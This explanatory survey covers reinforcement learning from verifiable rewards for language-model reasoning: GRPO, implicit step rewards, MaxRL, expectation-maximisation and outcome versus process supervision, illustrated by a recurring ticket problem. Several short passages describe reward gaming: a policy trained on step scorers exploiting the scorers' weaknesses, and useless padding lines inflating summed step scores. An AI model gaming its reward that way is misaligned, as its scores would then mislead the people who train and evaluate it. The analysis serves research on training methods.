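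Sutton and colleagues wrote in 2000 that REINFORCE, the basic algorithm that multiplies each gradient by the reward obtained, learned much more slowly than methods with a learned value function. They added that such a function appeared essential for rapid learning. GRPO has no learned value function but has still trained strong reasoning models. Pre-training probably explains much of this, since it gives the policy a reasonable chance of success from the start.

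GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which every rollout fails. The pass rate may be zero, in which case no training step changes it and more sampling won't help. Or the pass rate may be low but positive, and the group may have had no successes by chance. In a group of 16 rollouts, all of them fail 19% of the time at a pass rate of 10%, 85% of the time at 1%, and 98% of the time at 0.1%.

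In *Self-Evolution Reasoner*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) get around this by showing a copy of the model the correct answer, having it reason towards that answer, and training the policy on the copy's predictions. The verifier is then no longer the only part of training that uses the correct answer.

When a rare success appears, GRPO gives it a large advantage. In groups of five, a correct response gets an advantage of +1.79 if it's the only correct one and +0.45 if four are correct, according to *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026). But rare good steps still gain probability slowly, because the average reinforcement a step receives is proportional to its probability. A step that raises the pass rate by 50 points but appears once in a thousand rollouts gets a hundredth as much reinforcement as a step that raises it by 10 points and appears in half of them.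 *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) reports a similar bias in formal theorem proving, where GRPO mainly reinforced proofs that were already likely and largely ignored rare correct ones.

### Whether GRPO contains a step-level reward

Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, argue that the contrast between rewarding outcomes and rewarding steps is partly an illusion. Rollouts in a group often begin with the same text, so they can be arranged in a tree by their shared openings. Each stretch of text between two branching points can then count as a step. They define the reward for that step as the mean outcome reward of all the rollouts that pass through it.

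In the ticket group, A and C share the step "4×3=12" and then diverge. The step's reward is the mean of their rewards, 1 and 0, which equals the group mean, so its advantage is 0. The false claim in B occurs only in that rollout, so it gets B's reward of 1 and an advantage of +1. These advantages match the net pushes from the worked update. Sullivan and Koller prove that, in general, GRPO with these step rewards has exactly the same objective as GRPO with outcome rewards.

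The proof assumes that every token has the same weight, which is not true of the original GRPO but is standard in common software packages. It also assumes that the policy is updated only once per batch of rollouts, so that clipping has no effect.

The result matters only if some rollouts in a group share an opening beyond the question. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics, this happened in all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six rollouts, and in all 1,100 groups of 36. The overlap grew as training went on and the policy's outputs became less varied.

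The equivalence is correct because the sum of several rewards equals their mean multiplied by the number of rollouts, but it adds no information to the outcome rewards. Each implicit step reward estimates the pass rate after a step, often from two or three rollouts. Once a rollout has diverged from all the others, the rest of it gets the plain outcome reward. Two rollouts that make the same inference in different words don't share a step. A group counts as overlapping even if its rollouts share only a few opening words. Unlike a process reward model trained to recognise correct steps, the implicit one gives the claim about 6 people the full reward.

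Sullivan and Koller use the idea to find a weakness in GRPO. In their example, three of six rollouts share an opening and earn 1, 0 and 0, while the other three earn 0.5 each. The shared opening averages 0.33, below the group's average of 0.42, so GRPO makes the opening less likely, even though the best rollout in the group begins with it. GRPO also applies this update three times, once for each rollout that shares the opening. Their modified algorithm, λ-GRPO, divides the update for a step by the number of rollouts that share it.

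The test used a small decision tree in which one path earned 1, the paths closest to it earned a negative reward, and all others earned 0.7. In one setting, GRPO took the best path 0% of the time after training, and λ-GRPO took it 75% of the time. On benchmarks, λ-GRPO did better in 15 of 20 comparisons, though many of the differences were within the margin of error. Common steps are supposed to count for more in an estimate of the policy gradient, so the multiplication by three is not a mistake in GRPO. The problem comes from the gradient itself, which credits an opening according to how the current policy usually finishes it.

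### A task where answer-only reward provably teaches the steps

Rewarding the answer doesn't guarantee that a policy will learn a good step-by-step method. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that it can lead to one on a simple task, for a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

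The input is a shuffled list of arrows that form two separate chains, followed by a starting point. The model has to name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. For instance, if the chains are 3→8→1→6 and 5→2→7→4 and the starting point is 8, the correct answer is 6. The model writes one number after another until it writes either 6 or 4. The reward is 1 for the correct end and 0 for the other, so a blind guess between the two is right half the time.

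The direct solution is "1, 6", which follows the arrows. This task's version of trace B is "7, 6", which earns the same reward even though it jumps to the other chain and back where there are no arrows.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before writing its next token. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of layers, some chains are too long for the model to answer reliably without intermediate steps. The proof assumes that the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. The result also holds if the model can write a fixed number of intermediate steps, so the number of steps must grow with the length of the chain.

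The reward depends only on the last number written, so it doesn't distinguish good solutions from bad ones. With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer with a single layer can get as close to full reward as desired either by following the arrows or by wandering. A model constructed to wander usually moves backwards along the chain, sometimes moves forwards, and almost never leaves it. It may take arbitrarily long, but it nearly always reaches the correct end.

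**With easy examples, the model learns the direct solution.** An easy example starts within a fixed distance of the end of its chain. If a fixed share of the training examples are easy, policy gradient training brings the probability that the model follows the arrow at each step as close to 1 as desired. The required training time grows with the square of the chain length. The trained model also handles starting points further from the end than any in its training data.

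If every training example starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain's length away from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes for a training time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

The difference comes from how much a single good step changes the pass rate. At the start of training, the model sometimes jumps to a distant point, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. Suppose it has a 10% chance of jumping at each step and otherwise moves one step towards the correct end. From three steps away, it succeeds about 86% of the time, and one correct step raises that by 4 percentage points. From fifty steps away, it will almost certainly jump before it arrives, so its pass rate is about 50.3%, and one correct step adds only 0.03 points.

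About half of the rollouts on these hard problems succeed, so a group usually contains both right and wrong answers and the GRPO advantages aren't zero. But the successes have almost nothing to do with the steps, so averaging over them leaves almost no signal. A pass rate far from both 0 and 1 therefore doesn't guarantee a useful signal. Easy examples help with hard ones because the same parameters control the forward step everywhere on the chain, so the model can learn the step near the end and use it earlier in the chain.

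The positive theorem depends on strong assumptions. The transformer has one layer and a simplified (linear) form of attention, and only part of it is trainable. The gradients are exact, so there is no sampling noise. The starting examples must be either easy or fairly hard, with none in between, though the researchers think this restriction is only an artefact of the proof. The untrained model must also already be somewhat more likely to move forwards than backwards.

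Experiments on the same task relaxed most of these assumptions, using sampled rollouts and training the whole layer from small random values. On chains of 4, 8 and 12, accuracy was 100%, 100% and 99.3% respectively, and the model followed the arrows directly in 100%, 99.3% and 94.2% of cases. In another experiment with chains of 12, the model trained only on examples that started within four steps of the end, yet it solved every test example by the direct route, including those that started eleven steps away.

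Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained ordinary language models with GRPO on a harder, related task. Each problem was a shuffled list of equations in which some variables depended on others, and the model had to find the value of one variable. The answer was always 0 or 1, so guessing would score about 50%. The reward depended on the answer and the output format. The table shows accuracy on problems of complexity 15, where complexity is the length of the longest chain of dependencies leading to the answer.

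| Training problems | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity 15 only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| Complexity 1 to 15 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| Complexity 1 to 10 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Training only on the kind of problem used in the test left both models at about chance, while training only on easier problems worked far better.

The mixed sets were also more varied, so the researchers checked whether variety explained the gain by training Qwen on two sets with three levels of complexity each. It reached 96.8% with levels 5, 10 and 15, but only 52.9% with levels 13, 14 and 15. However, the problems can't all be too easy, since training on very simple ones alone also failed.

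They got a similar result with a much smaller model that they had pre-trained on worked solutions with 2 to 10 operations. They tested it on problems with 20 operations and counted a problem as solved if any of 128 attempts was right. The model solved 43.15% after training on 20-operation problems alone and 84.77% after training on problems with 10 to 20 operations.

The researchers had GPT-5.1 classify 100 of the trained Qwen model's correct solutions to a version of the equation task with a single chain of dependencies. In 98, the model traced the chain back from the target to a known value and then calculated forwards. No label or reward had specified that method. But both Qwen and Llama had extensive language pre-training, so these runs don't show that answer-only reward could produce the method from scratch. The theorem doesn't show this either, because it assumes the model already slightly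 prefers the right kind of step.

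## Treating the steps as hidden variables

Statisticians usually describe problems that are neither fully supervised nor unsupervised as having an observed input and output, with a hidden, or latent, variable between them. In RLVR with an answer key, the question and the right answer are observed, and the trace is the hidden variable.

The probability of an answer a to a question q is then a sum over every possible trace z:

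P(a | q) = Σ π(z | q) · π(a | q, z)

A finished trace usually determines its answer, so the second factor is 1 for traces that end in a and 0 for all others. The probability of the right answer is therefore the total probability of the traces that reach it, which is the pass rate p. For the ticket problem, the sum includes the sound trace A, the spurious trace B and every other trace that ends in 24.

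*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) applies this description to chains of thought in general. The description also explains majority voting, which estimates the answer with the highest probability summed over all the chains of thought that lead to it.

### Learning programs from their results

Researchers faced this problem well before language models wrote out their reasoning. Semantic parsing translates a sentence into a program, such as a database query. Researchers first trained parsers on sentences paired with programs, which only people who knew the formal language could write. *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (Goldman, Latcinnik et al., 2017) calls this strong supervision. In weak supervision, annotators supply only the result the program should return, which takes no special expertise.

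*Toward Code Generation* (Lee, Gottschlich and Roth, 2021) describes two systems that learned this way. Clarke and colleagues trained their parser with only a yes-or-no signal, and it was still competitive with fully supervised parsers on questions about geography. Liang and colleagues trained theirs on pairs of questions and answers.

The drawback is that a wrong program can produce the right result. *Policy Shaping and Generalized Update Equations for Semantic Parsing from Denotations* (Misra, Chang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a table of players and the question of which nation scored the most points. A correct program finds the row with the most points and returns its nation, England. A program that looks up Karen Andrew, who happens to be the top scorer, also returns England, and so does one that returns the nation in the first row. If the table listed the lowest scorer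 first, the first-row program would return Wales. Wrong programs that return the right answer are called spurious, and trace B is their counterpart in the ticket problem.

Goldman and colleagues worked on a task where spurious programs were especially common, because the only possible results were true and false, and a random program had about an even chance of being right. Each sentence in their data came with four different pictures, so they counted a program as successful only if it was right about all four. That cut the chance of a lucky match from 1/2 to 1/16. This wasn't enough by itself, so they also had to write programs by hand for 106 sentence templates.

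Changing the inputs would also expose some spurious traces on the ticket problem. A trace that calculated 4×3×2×1 would reach 24, but it would fail for a family of 5, whose fare is 40. Trace B would pass this test because doubling the number of people gives the right total for a family of any size.

### Sharing credit among successful programs

In *From Language to Programs*, Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) trained parsers to follow instructions such as moving the man in the yellow hat to the left of the woman in blue. Their data contained the scenes before and after each instruction was carried out, but no programs. On average, at least 1,600 programs turned one scene into the other, and almost none of them captured what the instruction meant.

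They compared reinforcement learning with maximum marginal likelihood, the usual objective for hidden variables ("marginal" refers to summing over the hidden part). Reinforcement learning maximises the sum of the pass rates across examples, while maximum marginal likelihood maximises their product, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms. Pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1 on two examples have the same sum as 0.5 and 0.5, but their products are 0.09 and 0.25, so the marginal likelihood is higher for the second pair.

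The two objectives also weight successful programs differently in the update. In reinforcement learning, a program's weight is its current probability, so the weights for one example add up to its pass rate. Marginal likelihood rescales them to add up to 1, which gives hard examples as much total weight as easy ones. Within an example, though, both objectives weight successful programs in proportion to their probability. If a spurious program is 100 times as probable as the correct one, it gets about 99% of the weight. Spurious programs often start out more probable because they tend to be shorter, and the update then makes them even more probable.

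Guu and colleagues tried to correct this by raising each weight to a power β and rescaling. Setting β to 1 gives ordinary marginal likelihood, while setting it to 0 gives equal weight to every successful program the search finds. The table shows the percentage of test examples with the right final scene after five instructions, in the three domains of their data.

| Weighting of successful programs | ALCHEMY | TANGRAMS | SCENE |
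|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Marginal likelihood (β = 1) | 48.3 | 34.3 | 33.5 |
| Equal (β = 0) | 46.3 | 23.5 | 42.4 |

The first row understates how well reinforcement learning performs, because it combines reinforcement learning's weights with a search procedure designed for marginal likelihood. REINFORCE with random sampling and some added exploration scored 44.6, 37.3 and 33.9, about level with standard likelihood training. Equal weights helped a lot in SCENE, which has the most complex programs, and hurt in TANGRAMS.

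One training example shows why the likelihood of the right result is an incomplete measure of learning. The instruction identified two people by their shirts and hats. The parser trained with standard marginal likelihood put 88.7% of its probability on a program that ignored clothing and moved person 2 to position 2. The parser trained with the new method spread its probability over several programs, including correct ones, and gave the right result a lower total probability. On test examples, the first parser referred to people only by position, while the second had also learned to use shirts and hats.

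These parsers started from random parameters. A pre-trained language model already assigns somewhat higher probability to sensible steps, so fewer of its successful traces should be spurious.

### The pass rate and its logarithm

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, bring the comparison to RLVR. For one question, ordinary reinforcement learning maximises p and maximum likelihood maximises log p. The logarithm can be expanded as

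log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

The first term is p − 1, which differs from p only by a constant, so ordinary reinforcement learning is a first-order approximation of maximum likelihood. The approximation is good for easy questions and bad for hard ones. At p = 0.9, log p is −0.105 and the first term is −0.1, but at p = 0.01, log p is −4.6 and the first term is only −0.99.

Each power (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k attempts all fail. The later terms therefore reward the model for succeeding at least once in many attempts. The MaxRL method keeps the first T terms, where T depends on how many rollouts are available.

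The gradient of each objective is the gradient of p multiplied by a weight that depends on the pass rate:

| Objective | Weight | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 10.1 | 2 | 10.1 |
| MaxRL, T = 16 | (1 − (1 − p)ᵀ)/p | 14.9 | 2.0 | 1.01 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1/p | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |

Relative to a question at 50%, maximum likelihood gives a question at 1% fifty times the weight, and GRPO gives it about five times the weight. GRPO also puts extra weight on questions that the model nearly always gets right. (Its row is for very large groups.)

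The size of the update depends on both the weight and the gradient of p, which is small on hard questions. In the simplest case, a single score decides between success and failure, and the gradient of p with respect to that score is p(1 − p). Ordinary RL's update on the 1% question is then about a twenty-fifth as large as its update on the 50% question. With GRPO it is about a fifth as large, and with maximum likelihood it is about twice as large.

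Tajwar and colleagues prove that the likelihood gradient is an average over successful traces only:

∇log p = average of ∇log π(z | q) over traces z that reach the right answer

This follows because the gradient of p is the sum of π · ∇log π over successful traces, and dividing by p turns each π into the probability of that trace given that the attempt succeeded.

This suggests a simple way to estimate the gradient. If K of N rollouts succeed, ordinary RL adds up the gradients of the successful rollouts and divides by N, while MaxRL divides the same sum by K. Tajwar and colleagues prove that dividing by K gives, on average, the gradient of the expansion with N terms. Extra rollouts therefore bring MaxRL's objective closer to maximum likelihood, whereas in ordinary RL they only make the estimate less noisy.

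In practice, MaxRL also subtracts the group's mean reward, so failures do affect the update. Its advantage is (reward − mean)/mean, while GRPO divides the same difference by the standard deviation. On the four ticket traces, the two methods give the same advantages. With one success in 16 rollouts, MaxRL gives the success +15 and each failure −1, while GRPO gives +3.87 and −0.26. The ratio of the success's advantage to each failure's is 15 to 1 in magnitude under both methods. MaxRL changes how much weight each question gets, but not how credit is divided among the traces for a question, so it treats traces A and B alike.

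### Experiments with MaxRL

Tajwar and colleagues' first experiment had no traces. They trained an image classifier on ImageNet, where the exact likelihood is easy to compute, and rewarded it for sampling the right class. Ordinary RL made no meaningful progress from its low starting pass rate, even with many samples per image. MaxRL came close to exact likelihood training once it had enough samples.

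They then trained a small transformer on a million mazes. MaxRL with 4 rollouts per maze did better than RLOO (a close variant of ordinary RL) with 128 rollouts, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128.

On GSM8K, a 360-million-parameter model trained for up to 50 passes over the same problems. GRPO and RLOO reached their best accuracy after about 10 passes. MaxRL improved more slowly at first, but it overtook them at around 30 passes and was still improving at the end.

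The largest runs trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO's single-attempt accuracy. The difference was larger in pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. GRPO's pass@k fell below the untrained model's at large k, while MaxRL improved on the untrained model in 7 of 8 comparisons. With a perfect verifier to pick the correct attempt, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO for the same result.

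*SoftmaxGRPO* (Hernandez, Koo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the effect on single-attempt accuracy is modest. It replaces GRPO's advantages with ones that, for right-or-wrong rewards, fall between those of ordinary RL and MaxRL. On GSM8K, problems with pass rates of 90% or more accounted for 36.4% of the total gradient under GRPO and 10.0% under the new method. Accuracy rose from 73.5% to 75.8%. On two other tasks, the gain was less than one point.

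### Whether the logarithm is the right objective

Tajwar and colleagues call maximum likelihood the principled objective and treat ordinary RL as a workaround because maximum likelihood is hard to compute. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, had already shown that several algorithms maximise some increasing function of the pass rate p, and they saw no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself. The function is p for ordinary RL, approximately log p for averaging over successes, and approximately the arcsine of √p for GRPO. With a single question, maximising any of these functions also maximises p. With many questions, they still share the same optimum if the model is flexible enough to answer every question correctly.

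*CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) objects that the classical guarantees for maximum likelihood assume a fixed population of data, whereas in RLVR the data change with the policy. This seems only partly right, because with an answer key the questions and answers are fixed, and only the traces sampled to estimate the sum depend on the policy. But the guarantees still give little reason to prefer log p to p. They concern how well one can estimate something from noisy data, while the answers in a good key aren't noisy and a perfect policy would maximise both.

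The case for the logarithm is therefore mostly practical. It depends on whether giving hard questions more weight helps a limited model with limited training, and the extra weight also adds noise. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) studies a family of objectives with weights p^(−γ), where γ = 0 is ordinary RL and γ = 1 is maximum likelihood. Its analysis implies that the best γ depends on the evaluation metric and the noise, and need not be 1.

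Rare successes may also be the least likely to come from sound reasoning. Suppose the model finds a sound solution to a hard question in 0.1% of attempts and reaches the right answer by luck in another 0.9%. Nine out of ten successful traces are then spurious, and because the overall success rate is 1%, maximum likelihood multiplies their effect by 100. The benchmarks used for MaxRL score only final answers, so their results can't show how often this happens.

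### Inferring the traces, then training on them

Expectation-maximisation (EM) is the classic algorithm for hidden variables. Applied to reasoning, it alternates between two steps:

1. **Expectation:** infer which traces could explain the right answer, given the current policy.
2. **Maximisation:** train the policy on those traces as if they had been in the data.

The first step uses Bayes' rule to find the probability of a trace given that the answer was right. This is π(z | q)/p if the trace reaches the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. The table shows the calculation for the three openings of the ticket problem, using the invented pass rates from the previous section (0.8, 0.3 and 0).

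| Opening | Share of all rollouts | Share of successful rollouts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×3=12 | 0.50 | 0.87 | +0.37 |
| "there are 3×2=6 people" | 0.20 | 0.13 | −0.07 |
| 4+3=7 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |

The differences are the gradient of log p with respect to the scores of the openings. They also equal the average pushes from the policy gradient (+0.170, −0.032 and −0.138) divided by the pass rate, 0.46. So for a single question, inferring the hidden steps from the answer moves the policy in the same direction as rewarding rollouts for the answer.

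After a single round of EM, a sufficiently flexible policy could match the inferred distribution over whole traces exactly. It would then answer the ticket problem correctly every time, but 13% of its traces would start with the claim about 6 people. Further rounds wouldn't change this, because every rollout would already succeed. Conditioning on the right answer excludes traces that end in a wrong one, but it doesn't distinguish sound reasoning from spurious reasoning in the traces that remain.

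Training on other questions can separate correct steps from spurious ones, because the same parameters produce the steps for every question. Guu and colleagues point out that the correct reading of "yellow hat" works in every example that mentions one, while spurious programs follow no consistent pattern. The effects of the spurious programs may therefore cancel out across examples.

Nobody can list every possible trace, so practical versions of EM sample from the policy and keep the successes. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) shows that these are valid samples from the inferred distribution when the trace determines the answer. But with 16 attempts per question, this method keeps an average of 8 traces for a question with a 50% pass rate and 0.16 for one with a 1% pass rate. Pooling all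 the successes weights each question by its pass rate, which gives ordinary RL, while averaging within each question first gives MaxRL. Yao and colleagues instead vary the number of attempts according to each question's difficulty and gradient size, which made training converge two to four times as fast.

Phan and colleagues handle hard questions by storing one successful trace for each question and reusing it whenever a new attempt fails. On GSM8K, their method outperformed fine-tuning on human-written solutions. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) trains a model to sample directly from the inferred distribution, then fine-tunes on the model's samples.

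Yao and colleagues warn that showing the model the right answer and asking for a trace that leads to it produces a different distribution from the one EM requires. In their preliminary experiments, models often wrote wrong reasoning and then gave the correct answer.

### Rewards that don't fit

So far, the reward has been 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else, so the average reward can be read as a probability. Tajwar and colleagues say that MaxRL doesn't extend directly to other rewards, such as partial credit for passing some of the unit tests.

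Hernandez and colleagues offer a partial extension that weights each rollout by e^(R/τ), where R is the rollout's reward and τ controls how strongly high rewards dominate. In very large groups, this maximises the logarithm of the average of e^(R/τ). In small groups with three or more reward levels, the update generally isn't the gradient of any objective. Even where the objective exists, it is a likelihood only by analogy, because the designer chooses τ.

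Penalties cause a different problem. *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Xu, 2026) generalises the inference step by making each rollout's inferred probability proportional to its original probability times its reward, so rewards can't be negative. Suppose a designer gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, and the policy produces each a third of the time. A constant must be added to every reward to remove the negative value. Adding 1 makes the inferred probabilities 2/3, 1/3 and 0, while adding 2 makes them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. This arbitrary constant doesn't affect the direction of the average policy gradient, but it changes which attempts EM treats as explanations.

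Xu's practical algorithm subtracts the average reward, which gives below-average rollouts negative weights. Negative weights can't be probabilities, so the theorem that exact EM never lowers the expected reward doesn't apply to this algorithm. It still performs about as well as GRPO. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-7B, it scores 88.8% and GRPO scores 86.7%. On harder problems with a 14B model, it scores 80.8% and GRPO scores 81.6%.

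Many tasks, such as coding problems, also have more than one correct answer, and p is then the probability of writing any of them. Davis and Recht note that maximising log p is then no longer a natural form of maximum likelihood, because the data don't contain a particular answer whose probability to maximise. The hidden-variable formula still works if "passed the tests" counts as the observation, but that is a weaker label than an answer.

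*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains the model on a reference answer. Its method, JEPO, rewards a reasoning trace by the log-probability the model assigns to the reference answer after that trace, and also trains the model to write the answer. JEPO needs no verifier, so it can train on long mathematical proofs. However, it gives no credit for a correct answer in another form, because adding up the probabilities of all equivalent answers is usually impractical. On proofs, JEPO beat supervised fine-tuning at predicting the reference text, which is different from writing a valid proof.

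With majority voting, the correct answer and the steps are both hidden variables, so the problem is unsupervised for both.

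## What step-level supervision adds

In RLVR with an answer key, the reasoning trace is a hidden variable. Step-level supervision, also called process supervision, gives the learner outside information about the trace.

The simplest form of step-level supervision is supervised fine-tuning on written solutions. Each solution gives a correct version of every step, but it shows only one way to solve the problem and gives no feedback on the steps the model would have written itself. A person can also mark the model's own steps. On the ticket problem, they would mark trace B's claim about 6 people as wrong and trace C's calculation as right, even though B reached 24 and C didn't.

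Nobody can mark millions of rollouts by hand, so researchers usually use human marks to train a process reward model (PRM), which then scores new steps automatically. For some tasks, a rule can score the steps instead, for instance by comparing a calculation with the reference solution or passing a proof to a checker.

Researchers use step scorers mainly to select among many solutions sampled from a fixed policy, or to train the policy on the scores. Training can lead the policy to exploit the scorer's weaknesses, and much of the evidence against step scorers comes from this use. Much of the evidence in their favor comes from selecting among solutions.

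### GRPO with a score on every step

GRPO has a version for step scores. It pools the scores of all the steps in a group of rollouts, then subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The advantage of a token is the sum of these normalised scores over its own step and every later step in the same rollout:

advantage of a token in step j = Σₖ≥ⱼ (score of step k − mean) / standard deviation

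Suppose that on the ticket problem a step scores 1 if it and every step before it are correct, and 0 otherwise. Both steps of trace A and the single step of trace C score 1, and all the steps of B and D score 0. Three of the seven steps score 1, so the mean is 0.43 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1.15 for a step that scored 1 and −0.87 for a step that scored 0.

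| Trace | Outcome reward, every token | Step scores, first step | Step scores, second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +2.31 | +1.15 |
| B | +1 | −1.73 | −0.87 |
| C | −1 | +1.15 | none |
| D | −1 | −1.73 | −0.87 |

Step-level supervision reverses the signs for B and C. The outcome rewards of A and C cancelled out on the line "4×3=12", but now A and C both push its probability up strongly.

But C now earns a positive advantage for an incomplete solution, because it left out the return journey and a missing step gets no score. If the line stating the answer counts as a separate step, C's calculation gets +0.57 and its answer gets −0.76, so the penalty correctly falls on the answer. How a solution is divided into steps can therefore affect what the policy learns.

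Adding up scores also encourages padding. If trace A included the true but useless line "12+0=12", the advantage of its first step would rise from 2.31 to 3.00.

### Where feedback lands and what it is based on

The granularity of feedback is easy to confuse with its source. Granularity is whether the feedback applies to the whole attempt or to each step, while source is whether it is based on the final answer or on the steps themselves. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* that a person evaluating a step might judge it directly or defer to the outcome it led to.

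| | Source: the final answer | Source: the steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Lands on the whole attempt** | Answer-key reward | One overall grade for a written proof |
| **Lands on each step** | Automatic step labels | Human marks on steps |

An automatic step label is the share of right answers a model gets when it finishes the problem from that step many times, so it estimates the pass rate after the step. Two early projects, Math-Shepherd and MiPS, calculated this label for every step of a solution. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) reduce the computation by searching only for the first error. They have a model continue several times from the midpoint of a failed solution. If any continuation reaches the right answer, they look for the error in the second half, and otherwise in the first half, repeating until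 one step is left. For a solution of 16 steps with 8 continuations each time, this takes about 32 continuations instead of 128.

"Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision" collected over 1.5 million step labels without human annotation. A process reward model (PRM) trained on these labels, combined with weighted voting over sampled solutions, raised Gemini Pro's score on MATH-500 from 51% to 69.4%. Some of that gain may come from the voting.

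The labels can be quite different from human marks. Math-Shepherd labels a step correct if at least one continuation succeeds. The table uses the invented pass rates from the policy gradient example, and its last column shows the chance that at least one of 8 continuations succeeds.

| Opening | Human mark | Pass rate after it | Chance of a "correct" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×3=12 | Right | 0.8 | over 99.9% |
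| "there are 3×2=6 people" | Wrong | 0.3 | 94% |
| 4+3=7 | Wrong | 0 | 0% |

The opposite error happens on hard problems. If the policy finishes correctly only 5% of the time after a good step, all 8 continuations fail in about two cases out of three, and the step gets a label of 0. The binary search relies on neither error occurring.

On average, automatic step labels measure the same thing as outcome rewards, but with much less noise. They don't show that a step is false if the policy often reaches the right answer from it.

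The extra continuations aren't necessary either. In *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) copy each attempt's final label, right or wrong, to all of its steps and train a model to predict it. They prove that the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average label of the attempts that pass through the step. This average is also the step reward that Sullivan and Koller found inside GRPO. With enough attempts, it approaches the pass rate.

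Yu and colleagues argue that the pass rate is also better for guiding a search. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24. Any accurate calculation is a correct step, but many correct steps leave numbers that cannot make 24. Their 7B model solved 78.7% of these puzzles when predicted pass rates guided its search, compared with 11% when it took its most probable continuation.

### Similar answers, different traces

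Uesato and colleagues made the first thorough comparison of outcome and process supervision, using a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model on GSM8K.

For outcome supervision, researchers in one study prompted a model with five worked examples and sampled 96 traces for each training problem. They kept the traces that reached the right answer, fine-tuned the model on them, and repeated this for five rounds. For process supervision, they fine-tuned the model on the dataset's human-written solutions. These solutions supplied hundreds of tokens of supervision per question, while the answers supplied one to four.

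The study measured final-answer error, the share of problems answered incorrectly, and trace error, the share of correct answers reached with at least one wrong step. To estimate trace error, people checked 200 correctly answered problems per model. "RL" in the table means repeated rounds of sampling and fine-tuning.

| Training | How it picks from 96 samples | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
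| RL on answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| RL on answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| RL on ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Written solutions, then RL on ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Written solutions, then RL on PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

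The first two rows show the best-known result. Training on answers alone gave almost the same final-answer error as imitating full solutions, but considerably more right answers with faulty working. In one such case, the model had to work out how many masks someone uses in two days. It wrote that there are "2 days in a day" and multiplied by 2.

The trace error rates are rough estimates because they depend on how mistakes were counted. For training on answers, the rate was 7.9% when both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% when one was enough. For training on written solutions, the same two counts gave 4.8% and 18.0%, so the ranges overlap considerably.

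Uesato and colleagues used step labels to train the PRM, not the models in those two rows. Annotators looked for the first major mistake in each of 1,560 model solutions. Every step before the mistake was labelled "correct" and the rest "incorrect", which gave 9,856 labels. Choosing solutions with this PRM was only slightly better than choosing them with the outcome reward model (ORM). Because there were so few labels, the researchers started the PRM from the trained ORM's parameters, so it had learned from both outcome and step labels.

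Although the ORM was trained only on final answers, its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels only 77% of the time. The result of Yu and colleagues partly explains this. The ORM makes a prediction after every step, without seeing the steps that follow. If a solution starts correctly but goes wrong later, the ORM should therefore score the early steps highly, which matches their step labels but not the outcome label. But agreement was similar when Uesato and colleagues considered only the last step, where no later mistake is possible. They suspect that checking the steps was easier for the ORM than working out the answer.

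The outcome reward model (ORM) was trained on outcome labels but produced scores close to step labels, and this seems to have improved the policy as well. Replacing the answer check with the ORM's scores during training reduced trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%, with no step supervision apart from the five examples in the prompt.

Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. It would probably work less well on tasks where many wrong lines of reasoning reach the right answer, such as judging whether descriptions of pictures are true or false, which Goldman and colleagues studied.

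### The case for marking steps

A year later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a clear advantage for step labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They worked at OpenAI with models based on GPT-4 and used MATH, a dataset of competition problems much harder than those in GSM8K. Human labellers marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 model solutions as positive, negative or neutral. In most of the data, they stopped at the first negative step.

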